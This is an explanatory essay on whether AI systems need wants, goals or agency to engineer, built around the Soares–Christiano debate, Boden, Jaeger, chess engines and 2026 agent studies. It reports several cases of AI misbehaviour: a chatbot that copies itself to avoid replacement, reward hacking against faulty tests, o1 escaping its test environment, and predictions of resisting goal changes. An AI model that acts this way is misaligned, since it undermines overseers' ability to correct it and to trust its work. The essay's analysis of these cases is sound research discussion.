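Soares and Cantrill agree that engineering requires wanting something. Cantrill is sure that machines want nothing, so he concludes that they can't engineer, while Soares expected machines to become able to engineer and concluded that they would come to want things. If they are right that engineering requires wanting, an AI that finishes a long engineering project is evidence for Soares's conclusion and against Cantrill's.

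### Tenacity

A later version of the argument puts more weight on persistence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement from the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, holds that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". On this view, an AI needs both the skill to anticipate obstacles and adapt to them and a disposition to continue without getting distracted or losing motivation. Without that disposition, even an excellent planner could abandon a project after a setback.

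Some problems take more tenacity than others. The supplement's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* says that an AI with good intuitions about drugs might cure Alzheimer's disease without being especially driven. Cancer is more likely to need a dogged, strategic investigator, and ageing more likely still. Since AI companies will keep taking on harder problems, they will produce more driven systems, whether or not they intend to. These systems can be driven without feeling determined, just as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played without any passion for chess.

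Experience with agents supports the first half of MIRI's requirement, skill at getting past obstacles, more than the second, a disposition to continue. The skill is scarce, whereas a few lines of code can make an agent continue. The agents that kept "improving" a sign-up page after sign-ups had started to fall would have done better with less persistence and a way to tell whether they were getting closer to their goal.

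The supplement also credits humanity's great works of science and engineering to tenacious individuals and institutions. An institution can pursue one aim for decades while its members come and go, because files, budgets and deadlines keep bringing new people back to the same work. Carlini's compiler was similarly built over many separate sessions, with the tests and the restart loop keeping them directed at the same result. A project can evidently persist even if each worker stays for only a small part of it.

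### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered Soares in 2023 by separating skill from wanting. A system that is very good at working out which action would do most to bring about X does not necessarily want X. If someone asked it the same question about Y, it might answer just as well. In that case the system has a general understanding of what leads to what, and the person asking supplied the goal.

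Soares had already answered this in part by arguing that no single reply could contain the whole plan. Even in chess, an adviser can't write out all of one side's moves before the game, because they depend on the opponent's. But others in the discussion pointed out that a player can consult the adviser again after every move. A harness calls the model repeatedly in the same way, so together they get past unforeseen obstacles, even though each call to the model only answers a question.

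By Soares's definition, the combination wants X. Christiano replied that if so, language models with tools already wanted things in 2023, and Soares could hardly say that they showed little sign of it. He also thought this kind of wanting didn't support Soares's larger warning that advanced AI would be dangerous. That warning depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, whereas anyone can change a prompted model's goal by changing the prompt. Soares's defenders answered that it still counts as wanting even if people can control it. They considered it a separate question whether people will keep that control as more of an AI's goals come from training.

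The two sides now disagree mainly about whether the desire belongs to the user, to the model together with its prompt, or to the model alone. They no longer disagree much about whether a system can finish a long project without feelings or a secret plan of its own.

Harvey (2024) argues that AI tools have no motivations of their own, so the people using them are solely to blame for any harm the tools cause. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, reaches a similar view by looking for volition in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine consists of symbols, states and rules for moving between them. Hill finds many ways to represent a goal in it but no place for an act of will that would produce the goal, and concludes that any apparent will in a program is the result of an earlier will.

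This is a good account of where the goal came from, but it doesn't explain how the AI pursues it. *The Road to Wanting* warns against confusing the two. Deep Blue's engineers wanted fame and promotion, but Deep Blue did the searching through possible moves, and it didn't share those wants. Similarly, Silas Alberti's wishes explain why Fable was working on his project at three in the morning, but not how it dealt with whatever went wrong while he was asleep.

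The case that a model wants something is stronger when its prompt is counted as part of it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience in 2025 about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this to mean that it didn't want to be shut down. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports from the transcripts that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email which said the company had abandoned that aim and included enough detail to show how it might copy itself. The apparent wish to survive served a goal that the researchers had written, so a different prompt might well have removed it.

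But the prompt can't explain everything a model does, because GPT-5.5 took shortcuts far more often than Claude Opus 4.7 on the same *SWE-Marathon* tasks. Models evidently have some standing preferences that don't come from the prompt. So far these are mostly about how to work, while the task itself still comes from the prompt.

### Boden's argument from needs

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI who died in 2025, thought that a machine could not want anything. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018) compares AI to a character in a Henry James story to whom no one has ever really mattered. Her argument starts from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs, which runs from food and shelter through safety, love and esteem to personal fulfilment. A man queuing for rye bread may be hungry, or want to paint it, or plan to test it for poison, but each goal matters to him because it ultimately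 serves some need. She argues that only living organisms have needs, because only they must satisfy them to go on existing. *The Future of Intelligence* (Boden, 2018), the lecture behind the essay, concludes that computers have "no real goals". AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when he lost to the chess computer Deep Blue.

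Taylor (2018), in *Three rules for any article on AI*, replies that Boden accuses another writer of assuming that machines can have goals they care about, but then assumes without proof that they can't. Taylor also distinguishes needing from wanting, since an AI needs electricity whether or not it cares about it.

*Meh bots* (2018) accepts that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but raises a dilemma for anyone who traces desire to feelings such as hunger. If the feeling of hunger helps to cause eating, it is part of the natural world, and a machine could in principle have it too. If it causes nothing, it is hard to see how it influences what people do. Neither answer helps Cantrill much, because machines could either acquire the missing feeling or work just as well without it.

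Boden's examples suggest that her argument concerns experience more than performance. AlphaGo, for example, won without caring. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her remark that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling", which doesn't concern how well it achieves them. She also drew the practical conclusions that people can't truly collaborate with AI, that it is largely unsuitable where a personal relationship is the point, as in caring for lonely people, and that decisions about things that matter require human judgment, even if AI helps with the reasoning. Only the last of these has much to do with engineering. It applies to choosing what to build and deciding whether the result is acceptable, not to designing, building or testing.

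*Machine wanting* (2013) argues that a machine that runs on pure logic will never be motivated or goal-directed, because wants are physical things or events, not propositions, and no chain of pure logic can end in one. This is a claim about behaviour, and if "goal-directed" means continuing to pursue the same outcome after a setback, today's agents are a counterexample. One could defend the argument by replying that an agent isn't a pure-logic machine, since it acts on the world and reads the results, but then the argument wouldn't apply to agents.

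The Quanta essay denies that current AI has desires of its own but, contrary to Cantrill, suggests that its lack of needs is part of what makes it useful. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told the magazine that an AI would truly care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which has to maintain itself and can fail. Such a machine would put its own existence before its assigned work. It might ask to postpone a job if it risked overheating, and it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

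That claim seems right about obedience but too strong about engineering. Human engineers have bodies to look after, and they still finish building servers. Di Paolo also says that a system with something at stake is invested in getting things right, and some of the agents that stopped early could have benefited from that investment.

### A chess engine

MIRI uses a chess engine as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps searching for strong moves whatever its opponent does, and if the opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. Christiano's distinction also fits Stockfish well. It searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score, and if a programmer reversed the sign of the score, much the same search would look for losing moves just as persistently.

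The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that a chess engine tries to win only in a very narrow sense. The engine doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, set traps suited to weak players or look for more games to win. Many goals would produce the same moves, and few of them would amount to trying to win in the wider world. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess engines are safe because they can do so little, not because they lack goals.

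Both points can be true, because a system's wants can be limited to the domain it works in. Stockfish doesn't resist being unplugged, because it evaluates only chess positions. Finishing an engineering project likewise requires pursuing goals only within that project. An agent building a compiler has to care, in the functional sense, about failing tests, but not about whether it builds the next compiler.

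The boundary is less clear for an agent than for a chess engine, because an agent can often see the program that runs it. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down its own loop, and so itself. It clearly wasn't protecting the loop, but we can't tell from an accident what it would have done if it had noticed that it was about to stop the loop.

### A contractor who doesn't care about the building

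Suppose a contractor agrees to build a library in a town he will never visit. He doesn't care whether the town has a library, but he wants his fee. When the steel is late he finds another supplier, and when the foundations flood he pumps them out and starts again. In Soares's sense, he wants the library finished. He would have built a car park as readily for the same fee, just as Christiano's system would serve Y. Boden could add that the fee matters to him because he has to eat.

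Philosophers call the contractor's desire for the library instrumental, because he wants it only as a means to something else. Someone with an intrinsic desire wants a thing at least partly for its own sake. Contractors like him put up many buildings, so long projects don't require an intrinsic desire for the product. Oxide's engineers may have loved their server, and that may have helped, but a team working only for its pay could also have found the missing voltage message.

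The contractor does want his fee, though, and will go home if it disappears. Agents seem different. Promises of money didn't improve their answers, and promises of outcomes they preferred didn't improve their writing, yet they worked anyway. So the agent probably isn't building the compiler in the hope of some further reward.

A third category, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realizer desires, fits better. These are desires for things that count as instances of what one wants. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to shout at a noisy neighbour, and keeping quiet is an example of tolerance rather than a means to it. If training has given a model a general tendency to do what users ask, then building the compiler is an example of doing what users ask. This would explain why an agent can work hard on a compiler today and equally hard on a proof tomorrow, without being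 paid for either.

If the contractor doesn't care about the building, his work is most likely to suffer where the inspector can't look. He might leave out the insulation behind a finished wall, for example. Reward hacking is the same fault, and the agents that wrote code to satisfy one faulty test showed it. But some contractors who care nothing for libraries still insulate the walls, because they won't do bad work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and there is no reason to think it cared more about the program than the others did. A preference for honest work can apparently replace much of the motivation that would come from caring about the product.

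### An agent given a new goal halfway through

The two sides' predictions differ most clearly in the last case. MIRI predicts that an AI pursuing one goal will try to avoid being switched to another or shut down, because either would make the first goal less likely to be achieved. Hinton told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't work like this. Someone you send for coffee doesn't start accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Christiano's account suggests that a prompted agent will simply switch to the new goal. Boden's view also makes resistance unlikely, since neither goal would matter to the machine.

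The simulated investment funds come close to testing this. Some agents kept pursuing profit after the order to return to cutting emissions, but they seem mostly to have copied what they had recently been doing rather than held on to a goal. GPT-5-mini took over a fund that had already drifted and recovered fully once it had clearer instructions, which an agent defending its old goal would have had no reason to do.

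The chatbot with the renewable-energy goal did act against the company's change of plan, but it was still following its prompt, which had made the goal absolute. The case supports MIRI on what a system with a fixed goal may do, and Christiano on where the goal came from.

None of this refutes MIRI's prediction, which is about AI more capable than people and about changes to the AI's own goals. If a model's underlying aim is to follow instructions, new instructions don't conflict with it. To test whether the model would protect that aim, researchers would have to threaten that aim, for example by telling the model that further training will make it ignore its users.

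### Which predictions held up in 2026

Soares predicted that success at long projects and behaviour that looks like wanting would appear together, and they did. The clearest example is the November Fermat run, in which the agents kept working on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem until they proved it, despite one agent's very pessimistic forecast. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, because any system that finishes such a project will meet Soares's definition of wanting, whatever is going on inside it.

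There is little evidence in engineering for the bolder idea that this persistence would extend beyond the assigned task. Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents stayed idle without a task. Stronger agents in other trials did find projects, but their prompts often encouraged them to.

Christiano's main prediction has held up well. Within a few weeks, Fable 5.2 worked on a theorem, an operating system, three electronic devices and a newsletter business, each because someone asked it to. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was secretly attached to any of them.

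Soares also argued that an AI may not want what its trainers or users intended, just as evolution gave people desires that led them to have children, but people then invented birth control. Christiano, too, expected systems that earn high rewards in many settings to end up wanting the reward, or something that usually accompanies it. Reward hacking fits both predictions, because an agent usually has to do the work to pass the test, but sometimes finds a way to pass without doing it. Fable's cautious vending-machine business shows a different mismatch, since the model apparently gave up profit to avoid misconduct.

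These mismatches are much smaller than the ones Soares and Yudkowsky fear. The agents that worked on the compiler and the proofs delivered what people had asked for, with defects, but didn't substitute a project of their own. For someone planning to use such an agent, its other preferences matter more than whether it wants a compiler, because they are more likely to affect the parts of the work that no test covers.

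## Agency: whether lacking goals of one's own is a gap

The contractor doesn't care about the library, but he chose to become a contractor and could quit tomorrow to open a restaurant. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler made no such choices. Some researchers think this is the main difference between today's AI and an engineer, and that more persistence won't make up for it. Others reply that most engineers spend their careers on goals that someone else picked, and that the gap comes more from how people use the word "agency" than from anything AI fails to do.

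### Three levels of goal-setting

Agency in the weak sense means acting on goals, whatever their source, while agency in the strong sense means acting on goals one has set oneself. Choosing subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a goal someone else has given, falls between the two. A final goal is one that serves no further goal.

| Who | Goal that someone gave | Subgoals chosen on the way | Final goal of its own |
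|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's agents | A C compiler compatible with GCC | Which fault to fix next | None |
| The lead agent in the November Fermat run | The theorem and 59 milestones | Which statements to postpone and how to share out the rest | None |
| Fable 5.2 in Mollick's business experiment | A business earning $20,000 a year | The newsletter, its readers and its schedule | None |
| OpenAI's o3 in Szeider's study | To choose something to explore | An ant-colony algorithm and a program to test it | Disputable |
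| An engineer at a water company | Replacing a failing pump | The new model and the order of work | Outside this job, such as entering the profession |

The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) describes current systems in much the same way. People mostly specify the end goals, and the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out how to get there.

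Whether a goal counts as a subgoal or a final goal depends partly on how broad the instruction is. If someone tells an agent to do something worthwhile, whatever it picks serves that instruction, so a sceptic can always say that it chose only a subgoal. The same would be true of a graduate whose parents told her to make something of her life. Asking how much the instruction left open is more informative. Carlini's instruction left open the order of the work and most of the design, and Mollick's also left open the product and the customers.

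### Structure inside the model or around it

In *Critique of Agent Model* (June 2026), Xing, Deng and Hou compare AI agents with fully autonomous ones along five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its abilities arise within the system itself. In their view, only an agentive system could be truly autonomous in the open world. They propose a system that would break goals into smaller ones, develop its own identity, simulate the results of its actions and regulate itself. When Deng posted the paper online, he wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

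A workflow covers the situations its designers thought of, and a system that depends on one may have nothing to fall back on when the work goes beyond them. If that is a serious limit, a model without a workflow designed by people should be unable to organise a large job. The August agents on Fermat's Last Theorem did need a platform that specialists had designed, but in November, five months after the paper, the lead agent harnessed itself by building its own. People still supplied the theorem and the milestones, so the run showed progress on decision-making and self-regulation but none on setting its own goal.

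It also may not matter where the structure is. Zhong and Zhu count the harness as part of the system that does the engineering, and human engineers rely on checklists and calendars without anyone doubting their agency. The best argument that it does matter is that an engineer can write a new checklist when the old one stops working, but the November agents could do that too, at least for a proof.

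The case for a gap is stronger on learning. Xing and colleagues, quoted in Downes (2026), call for "continuous and endogenous" learning, in which an agent keeps updating its own parameters from real experience and simulated runs. Current agents normally keep the same parameters throughout a project and learn by writing notes. If notes are a poor substitute, an agent should fall behind on work that takes months of practice with an unfamiliar technology, especially where the skill is hard to put into words. Memory helped most models in *Beyond Final Scores*, but those runs lasted hours. *SWE-Marathon* and METR's suite can't settle the matter either, because an agent starts each task without having practised on the others.

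Identity seems less important for getting work done. *Position* (2025) argues that language-model agents have an identity crisis inherited from their underlying models, and that people are wrong to treat them as normal agents. It doesn't oppose using them, but calls for scientific tests of their robustness. Carlini's agents finished their compiler with only files to connect one session to the next, although an unstable identity ought to cause trouble in any project that outlasts a session. Such trouble did appear in the simulated investment funds, where some models continued an earlier model's drifted trades as if they had made those trades themselves.

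Chai and Railton point to companies and public institutions, which have no unified mind but pursue goals that no single member holds. A court can fine them or break them up for misconduct. A water company can build a reservoir without having a self, so the lack of a self is probably not what would stop a team of AI agents from doing the same.

### Persistence and planning

In 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin argued that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently. Such a machine would need to model the world, predict the effects of its own actions, and keep its goal when its understanding of the world changed. A chess engine trained on positions written in one notation, for example, generally can't apply its training to positions written in another. She expected general AI with this kind of agency to be more than ten years away.

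If she was right, AI should have been unable to finish any project long enough for something unexpected to happen. That was a fair description at the time. AutoGPT, a program that became popular that spring, had a model write its own list of tasks and work through it. Users often came back to find that it had produced a long list and run up a large bill without finishing anything.

Her claim about persistence has not held up, as METR's time horizons and the November Fermat run show. The claim about causes has also weakened, at least for software, because Opus 5.5 could hardly have beaten the human experts in *TasteVal* without some understanding of what a change would do.

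Her point about changes of understanding is harder to dismiss. Converting between formats is now routine, but sometimes the goal itself is stated in the wrong terms. Suppose a customer orders a faster server, and the engineer discovers that the delay is in the network. The engineer has to realise that the customer wanted a shorter wait, and change the job. The agent that wrote analyses of a website instead of attracting users to it failed at something similar. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on a very small version of the problem when it reported Vaid's faulty test. Neither case comes close to the proper test, which would be redesigning a product around what the customer needs.

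David Mumford, a mathematician who later worked on computer vision, sees a different obstacle. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), he compares a language model to a brain without its frontal lobe, which people use to plan and to direct their movements. Human agency takes about 20 years to develop. At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have minds of their own, and to remember past sequences of events. Adult planning develops in adolescence, as the long nerve fibres connecting the frontal lobe to the rest of the brain become insulated.

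Mumford thinks an AI office assistant would similarly have to start as an apprentice, learning its co-workers' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes. He proposes connecting a single language model to many agents, one for each workplace, and names the design after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. The agents would do the planning, but he doubts that deep learning, the method behind language models, is suited to choosing a sequence of actions. He thinks a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun might do better because it learns to predict how an action will change a simplified description of the scene.

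If deep learning can't plan, agents built on it should fail at jobs that need plans within plans. Six months after the essay, such agents succeeded at one of these jobs when they proved the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The doubt about planning was therefore wrong for work in which a checker confirms each finished piece.

The other prediction is that an AI that hasn't served an apprenticeship will do badly in a shared workplace. Mumford mentions OpenClaw, a personal assistant that sometimes deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. He also describes an AI running an office vending machine at Anthropic, which bought a supply of tungsten cubes that nobody wanted after an engineer asked for one as a joke. Those were earlier systems, but the evidence from stronger ones still tends to support him, including Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work and the Scion engineers'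 complaints about Claude. METR's time horizons can't settle the question because they don't cover work that involves going back and forth with people.

That skill has little to do with having goals of one's own. The vending-machine AI pursued a goal without understanding the joke. Mumford's apprentice would mostly learn what other people want, and it could become an excellent colleague without forming a final goal of its own.

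### An engine block and a coconut

The boldest argument that AI's lack of its own goals is a gap comes from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that only living things can discover new uses for objects, because only living things want anything.

1. An organism constantly makes and repairs its own parts. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, and this gives it goals, beginning with staying alive.
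2. Goals turn its surroundings into opportunities and obstacles, which psychologists call affordances. A bacterium, for instance, swims towards food.
3. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block drives a car, but it can also hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners.
4. An algorithm can find only the uses that follow from the categories and rules it already has.
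5. So an algorithm cannot improvise with whatever is lying around, as someone does who stops a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.

An AI should be unable to make an engineering repair that requires using a part for a purpose nobody designed it for or documented.

The fourth step was more convincing for the planning programs that Roli and colleagues had in mind. They accept that such a program could work out how to open the coconut if it had three facts: that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. Someone had to enter these facts into older programs by hand, but a language model has picked them up from ordinary text, along with similar facts about most objects in a workshop. By the paper's own reasoning, it should be able to find the new use.

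Roli and colleagues answer that the data and the training have already fixed a deep-learning system's categories implicitly, so whatever it finds isn't really new. But the person with the leaking ceiling also knew beforehand that corks plug holes. If every success counts as something the machine implicitly had already, no repair could refute the argument, and we can't use it to work out what AI can't build. They come close to admitting this when they write that if nobody could distinguish real agency from a good imitation by its behaviour, "our argument may be of no practical importance". They reply that their account explains more about living things, which may be true but doesn't help to predict what a machine will fail to do.

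The link to wanting is also doubtful. The robot in their example already has the goal of opening coconuts. It fails because it must take several steps, such as tipping the block over and moving the nut, and none of them looks like progress until the shell breaks. A hungry castaway would face the same difficulty. Hunger would give him a reason to keep trying, as the robot's instructions already do for the robot, but it wouldn't help him work out which step came next.

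The evidence from engineering agents is indirect and mixed. Reward hacking is a kind of improvisation, since an agent that takes a solution from the test files uses them in a way the designers didn't intend. But the cleverest improvisation in Carlini's project, the comparison with GCC, came from Carlini. Agents rarely found novel solutions to research tasks, but neither did the human experts in *TasteVal*. A fairer test would ask an agent with a robot arm to fix a leak using newly invented parts whose properties it could discover only by handling them.

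Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies the argument to language models. He accepts that an algorithm can have purposes and choose between tasks without direct human intervention, but holds that its goals always ultimately come from outside, unlike an organism's goal of staying alive.

That is true, but the organism didn't choose the goal of staying alive either. Evolution gave it that goal. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't "authentic", because their reactions seem to depend entirely on the kind of organism they are and not on what each one has learned. So a goal can be an organism's own, in Jaeger's sense, even if the organism didn't set it. Engineering needs other kinds of goals, such as building a server, which don't come from metabolism.

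The forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* disputes a different part of the case, Roli and colleagues' claim that an AI's outputs don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. It argues that this history is just an obscure name for memory, which language models have in both their weights and their context. The argument answers that claim, but Jaeger could accept it and still point out that memory doesn't give a machine anything to lose.

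By July 2026 Jaeger was stressing judgement. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that organisms differ from AI in being able to judge which problems are relevant. This version of his argument is much easier to test, because it implies that AI should be poor at choosing what to work on. METR's finding in November that models designed no useful evaluations supports him. Fable's choice of a newsletter business may be a counterexample, but Mollick stopped the experiment too early to tell. Even if Jaeger is right about the weakness, it doesn't follow that only a living thing could overcome it, because models may have had less training in choosing problems than in solving them.

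In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) denied that anyone could engineer even an insect's intelligence. They argued that the world consists of complex systems, such as weather and human conversation, whose elements and rules keep changing. No mathematical model fits such a system for long, they said, and machines need a model to work. They concluded that machines could not learn to hold real conversations, and noted that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a flight.

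Machines now hold long conversations every day. Landgrebe and Smith's argument went wrong by requiring too much accuracy. They use weather forecasts as an example of models that fail over longer periods, but a forecast that is good for three days is still very useful, and one can check a new forecast on the fourth. An agent that reads the result of each action before choosing the next works the same way, so it needs to be roughly right for only one step at a time.

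### Goals from parents and employers

Those who see no real gap can point out that each thing AI lacks can be supplied from outside. A few lines of code supply persistence, and models come up with goals when asked, as all of Szeider's did. Chai and Railton note that humans, too, acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals through social learning. A civil engineer may have learned to love bridges from her father and been assigned her current project by the county, but nobody concludes from this that she can't engineer.

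The best reply is that people can reject the goals they were given. According to Chai and Railton, living agents can revise their end goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible when circumstances change. Children as young as three or four resist requests from adults that they see as harmful or unfair. The civil engineer can tell the county that the bridge is in the wrong place, or leave the profession. If this is the important difference, whether an agent can change a goal matters more than where the goal came from.

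Whether AI can do this is disputed. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) says that agentic AI can already represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. This is plainly true of subgoals, which the November agents revised all day, but the evidence about final goals is much weaker. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the *TasteVal* tasks, which shows that models can turn down a goal. Developers presumably trained them to refuse some requests, but people also learn from their parents what to refuse. Proposing a better goal is harder than refusing a bad one. A good engineer does this when, for example, a county still wants a bridge after the river has moved. Researchers could test whether an agent can do the same by giving it a flawed commission, hiding evidence of the flaw in the project's files, and seeing whether it proposes an alternative.

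A model's goals may also be less durable than a person's. Someone who decides to build a boat will probably still want to next month, whereas a goal that a model states in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless it is saved. But software can save the goal in a file and reopen it later.

### Whether agency is one property

The disagreement is partly about what "agency" means. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls a system agentic if it is persistent, goal-directed, able to decide when to act, and at work in an open environment. The system doesn't have to originate its goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) requires behaviour organised by a lasting internal state and by objectives that the surroundings don't fully specify. A Venus flytrap meets that standard, but an AI may not, and might have to learn from the physical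 world before it could. A coding agent that runs on a schedule is therefore an agent by the first definition but may not be one by the second.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* also gives a practical reason to want the stronger kind. An AI with an internal drive towards the right objective would be safer to trust with a job than one that only responds to its immediate context. If today's models lack any such drive, their context should easily sway them. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna was easily swayed, but Claude Opus 5.5 never was. Claude had no body and no needs, so training can evidently make a model resist its context without them.

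*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates three questions: whether a system is an agent, how much agency it has, and whose authority it acts under. A hired engineer has a great deal of agency and uses it under authority delegated by her employer. On this view, an AI that works only on assignment could have as much agency as she does. *taxonomy of agents* argues that we call something an agent because doing so is a compact way to predict what it will do, and that different fields find different versions of the concept useful.

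Agency, like health, covers many things, and AI could still lack some of them, just as people still fall ill. Anyone who says AI lacks agency should therefore name the part it lacks, as a doctor would name the illness.

Chai and Railton's own position lies between the two sides. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
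- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- estimating the value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning and monitoring itself over time
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva scores low on this list. It can't plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust also scores low. Engineering agents score much higher on planning, but their learning during a project is limited, and their independence varies from one decision to another.

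Chai and Railton argue that the capacities on the list support one another, because acting on an expectation is a kind of experiment whose results improve the next action. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it got better as they removed human input. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a lack of independence holds AI back, since a system that only follows instructions can learn only what its instructors thought to try.

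AlphaZero didn't choose to play chess, and its developers gave it the goal of winning. It benefited from freedom over how to pursue that goal, and engineering agents have been gaining the same freedom. To show that AI also needs final goals of its own, someone would have to find an engineering job that an agent fails when a person assigns it but completes when the agent chooses it. People often complete projects as hobbies that they would fail to complete if assigned them. In the nearest experiment with AI, Zhou and Ackerman promised models outcomes that the models preferred, but this didn't improve the models' work.

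## Which limits would follow from having no motives

If current AI has no motives of its own, it starts nothing until a person or a program calls it, and it has no preference between outcomes until someone gives it a goal. Cantrill concludes that such a system can't engineer, but that conclusion covers several possible limits, and not all of them follow from a lack of motives. Some would be limits on the model itself, which human help couldn't remove, while others would apply only when the model works without people. For example, a bulldozer can't drive itself to a building site, but this doesn't limit the size of the hole it can dig once it has a driver.

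### The size and difficulty of what AI can build

People need a stronger reason to finish a long project because they tire and lose interest. If a harness can repeat the goal at the start of every session, an agent needs no extra motivation for the thousandth session, so the size of what it can build depends on how often it makes mistakes, how well it repairs them and whether it can divide the work.

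A better argument for a limit is that larger projects involve more choices the brief doesn't cover, such as how the windows of an operating system should behave, and a system without preferences has no basis of its own for making them. It can still choose for other people by following convention or predicting what users would like, as a tailor does when he cuts a suit he would never wear. If it predicts badly, it needs better judgement, because a strong preference for one kind of window would help only if its users happened to share it.

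People seldom leave agents alone for long. In an Anthropic study quoted on the website Ftrain, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes before control returned to the user, although METR had put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Short turns are weak evidence about what the model could finish alone, because a time horizon doesn't measure running time, and in real use Claude also pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

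### Noticing problems nobody asked about

Suppose the engineer replacing the pump smells gas in the next room. Nobody asked her to check for gas, but she doesn't want an explosion, so she investigates. An agent with no motive beyond its assigned task has a reason to deal only with problems that affect that task, so it has no reason to investigate a leak that doesn't affect the pump. It may still be very good at finding problems that do affect its task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that OpenAI's o1, a much older model, broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

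Having no motives does limit a model here when it works without people, but people can remove most of that limit with little effort. A standing instruction to report anything dangerous, whether or not it concerns the job, makes the gas leak part of the task. Developers can also train a model to report hazards, and proactive assistants already look for things their users haven't mentioned.

An instruction doesn't guarantee action. Kozachek and Srivastava found that their agents mentioned planted problems far more often than they worked on them. An instruction can also lead an agent to report too much. If it reports every loose screw, its users may stop reading before they get to the gas leak. Deciding which problems deserve attention takes judgement about what matters to people, and a model could have that judgement without caring about those things itself.

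### Choosing what is worth building

Engineers mostly build things that other people value, and a model can try to find out what those things are, as Fable did when it chose its newsletter business. This weakens the case for a limit, which looks strongest here because a system with no preferences would not itself find anything worth building.

The best evidence on who makes such choices in everyday work is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

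Claude therefore made nearly a third of the planning decisions, even with a person present. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. The study left out sessions that ran without a user, which make up a substantial share of use, so agents in general probably decide more than these figures suggest. The figures also include any decisions people chose to make but didn't have to.

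The model rated each user from novice to expert by how well they seemed to understand the task. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script had to enforce. An expert's prompt led to 12 actions on average, and a novice's led to five.

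Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. These rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Having a software job mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the standard 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

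A novice presumably wants a working program about as much as an expert does, so if Claude had lacked only a desire for the result, novices should have done about as well as experts. They did much worse, which suggests that knowledge of the problem was the scarcer human contribution. However, the expertise rating and the outcome came from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The study also can't show whether anyone went on to use the code.

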